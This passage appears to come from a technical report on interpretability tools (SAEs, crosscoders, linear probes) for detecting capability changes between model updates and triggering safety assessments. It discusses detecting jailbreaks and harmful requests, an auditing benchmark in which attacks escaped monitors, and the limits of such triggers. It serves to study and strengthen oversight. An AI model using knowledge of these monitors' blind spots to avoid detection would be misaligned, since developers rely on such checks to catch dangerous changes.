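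Training several crosscoders shows which differences recur, as it did for Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, but keeping only those would discard some real changes. If a real change has a 30% chance of getting its own latent in any one run, it will appear in at least one of three runs 66% of the time, but in at least two only 22% of the time. Reusing one SAE avoids this problem between updates because the latents stay the same, but anything that dictionary missed will be missing from every comparison. As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary.

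### Wrong automatic labels

Language models usually write the labels, and a good score doesn't show that a label is specific enough for an assessor. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave a judge model each label with 20 passages, ten that strongly activated the latent and ten chosen at random. They accepted the latent as interpretable if the judge sorted at least 80% of the passages correctly. Random passages are seldom about chemistry, so the label "chemistry" could pass this test whether the latent responds to nerve agents or to chemistry homework.

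Dugan and colleagues used a harder test, in which the judge had to predict how strongly each document activated the latent, including documents with weak or no activation. They kept only labels whose predictions correlated well with the actual activations. For a trigger, the test should also include near misses, such as documents about harmless chemistry for a latent labelled "chemical weapons".

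A latent with a good label may still not be a stable feature of the model. Paulo and Belrose found well-labelled latents with no close match in a second dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which they held some of the directions or activation patterns at or near random values. The labels for these SAEs' latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Choosing which labels count as worrying adds another source of error. To pick out concerning latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken gave Claude a list of topics such as prejudice, deception, violence and medical misinformation, with an example that marked advice to avoid gluten as potentially harmful. That list suits a broad audit of behaviour, but a capability trigger would need a list based on skills, because otherwise it would prompt reassessments over dietary advice.

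### Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth the extra effort. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept from a model's activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two at detecting harmful requests in a Gemma chat model, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect. A classifier based on a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

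Training the SAE further on chat text closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority, although it found the latents helpful for spotting flaws in its own dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that simple baselines matched SAEs even at spotting dataset flaws.

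Results on SAE latents from 2026 are mixed. *ObserverBench* (2026) includes an auditing task in which 1% of cases are attacks and the auditor can check only 2% of all cases. On average, 2.05 attacks escaped when the auditor used a linear probe and 4.67 when it used a classifier based on SAE latents. The result covers one model, layer and task. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that makes SAE latents more reliable on unfamiliar data, though probes on the raw activations still did better. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random SAEs also scored close to the trained ones at classifying text (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, one version let the cosine similarity between each direction and its random starting point fall as low as 0.8, which leaves considerable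 room for learning.

The best evidence in favour comes from Dugan and colleagues, who built detectors of AI-written text. On one set of unfamiliar documents, a classifier that used only well-labelled SAE latents scored 0.953 and a fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 0.856, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on familiar documents. Their main baselines did not include a linear probe on the same activations, so the result doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's. Anthropic calls SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but acknowledges that many SAE features are "boring" ones about syntax or particular words.

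Most of these comparisons involve a concept that researchers can already label, so they strongly support using linear probes when a developer has a particular concern. For example, the developer could train a probe on each version to recognise insecure code. If probe accuracy rose from 70% to 90% after an update, the new version would represent the flaws more clearly, which is a good reason to test whether it can also find and exploit them.

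A probe can only detect changes that someone has thought to label, and the negative results on SAEs are less relevant to finding other changes. Google DeepMind's team named model diffing as one of the directions it would explore instead of basic SAE research. But SAEs have no clear advantage in open-ended comparison either, since Kempf and colleagues did about as well by asking a language model to describe differences between answers. A trigger should therefore not depend on a feature dictionary alone.

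### Running costs

Training a crosscoder for every update is feasible, but the work has to be repeated each time. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each of their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations. Recording the activations and training one crosscoder took about 96 H100-hours, not including labelling. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens.

A reused SAE takes more compute at the start but much less for each update. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for small open models on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours per SAE on one A100. Once the SAE is trained, the developer only has to run the fixed text through each new version of the model. The table assumes that this text has ten million tokens and that the developer has stored what it needs from the reference checkpoint.

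| | New crosscoder for each update | One SAE reused |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to train the initial dictionary | none | 500 million |
| Tokens through each new version | 100–200 million | 10 million |
| Dictionary training after each update | a full run | none |
| Labels | a new list each time | the same list |
| Direction created by the update | can get its own latent | appears in the error or distorts old latents |

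On these figures, the reused SAE needs fewer tokens in total by the third to sixth update. For 59 null comparisons, crosscoders would need 59 training runs and, at the lower figure, 5.9 billion tokens, while the SAE would need 590 million tokens and no further dictionary training. The fine-tunes would take the same compute with either method.

Training a crosscoder on less data takes less compute but may make its results less repeatable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a smaller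 random sample eventually leads to the same latents, but only if there is a single best set of latents and training finds it. The experiments with different seeds suggest that one or both conditions usually fail.

It makes sense for a developer to reuse one well-trained SAE for routine screening, and to train a crosscoder or difference SAE only after an alarm or an unusually large update, when there is a reason to want a full list of new directions.

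### Why silence cannot cancel an assessment

In the table of 1,000 updates, 10 of the 865 that raise no alarm matter, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that an update matters from 5% to 1.2%. That figure is weak grounds for skipping an assessment, because it assumes the trigger catches 80% of the updates that matter, which nobody has established for capabilities. If the trigger catches 30%, the chance is 3.9%. If it catches only 10%, the same as its false-alarm rate, the chance stays at 5% and the absence of an alarm provides no information.

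Misses are also unlikely to be random. A model that has only learned to put familiar steps in a better order, or only gained a memory, may look unchanged in every comparison. If the comparisons all miss the same kinds of change, ten negative results provide little more evidence than one.

A false alarm leads to a test, which takes some time and money but exposes the mistake. A miss leads to no test, so the mistake can last until someone finds the new ability in use. A trigger should therefore only add assessments or bring them forward. Scheduled assessments, and those that follow a jump in task scores, should go ahead whatever the feature comparison shows.

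Developers could eventually run full assessments on some updates that raised no alarm, to estimate how often such updates contain important changes. If 30 of these assessments found no important changes, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of updates that raise no alarm contain one. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, 30 assessments would take at least six years.
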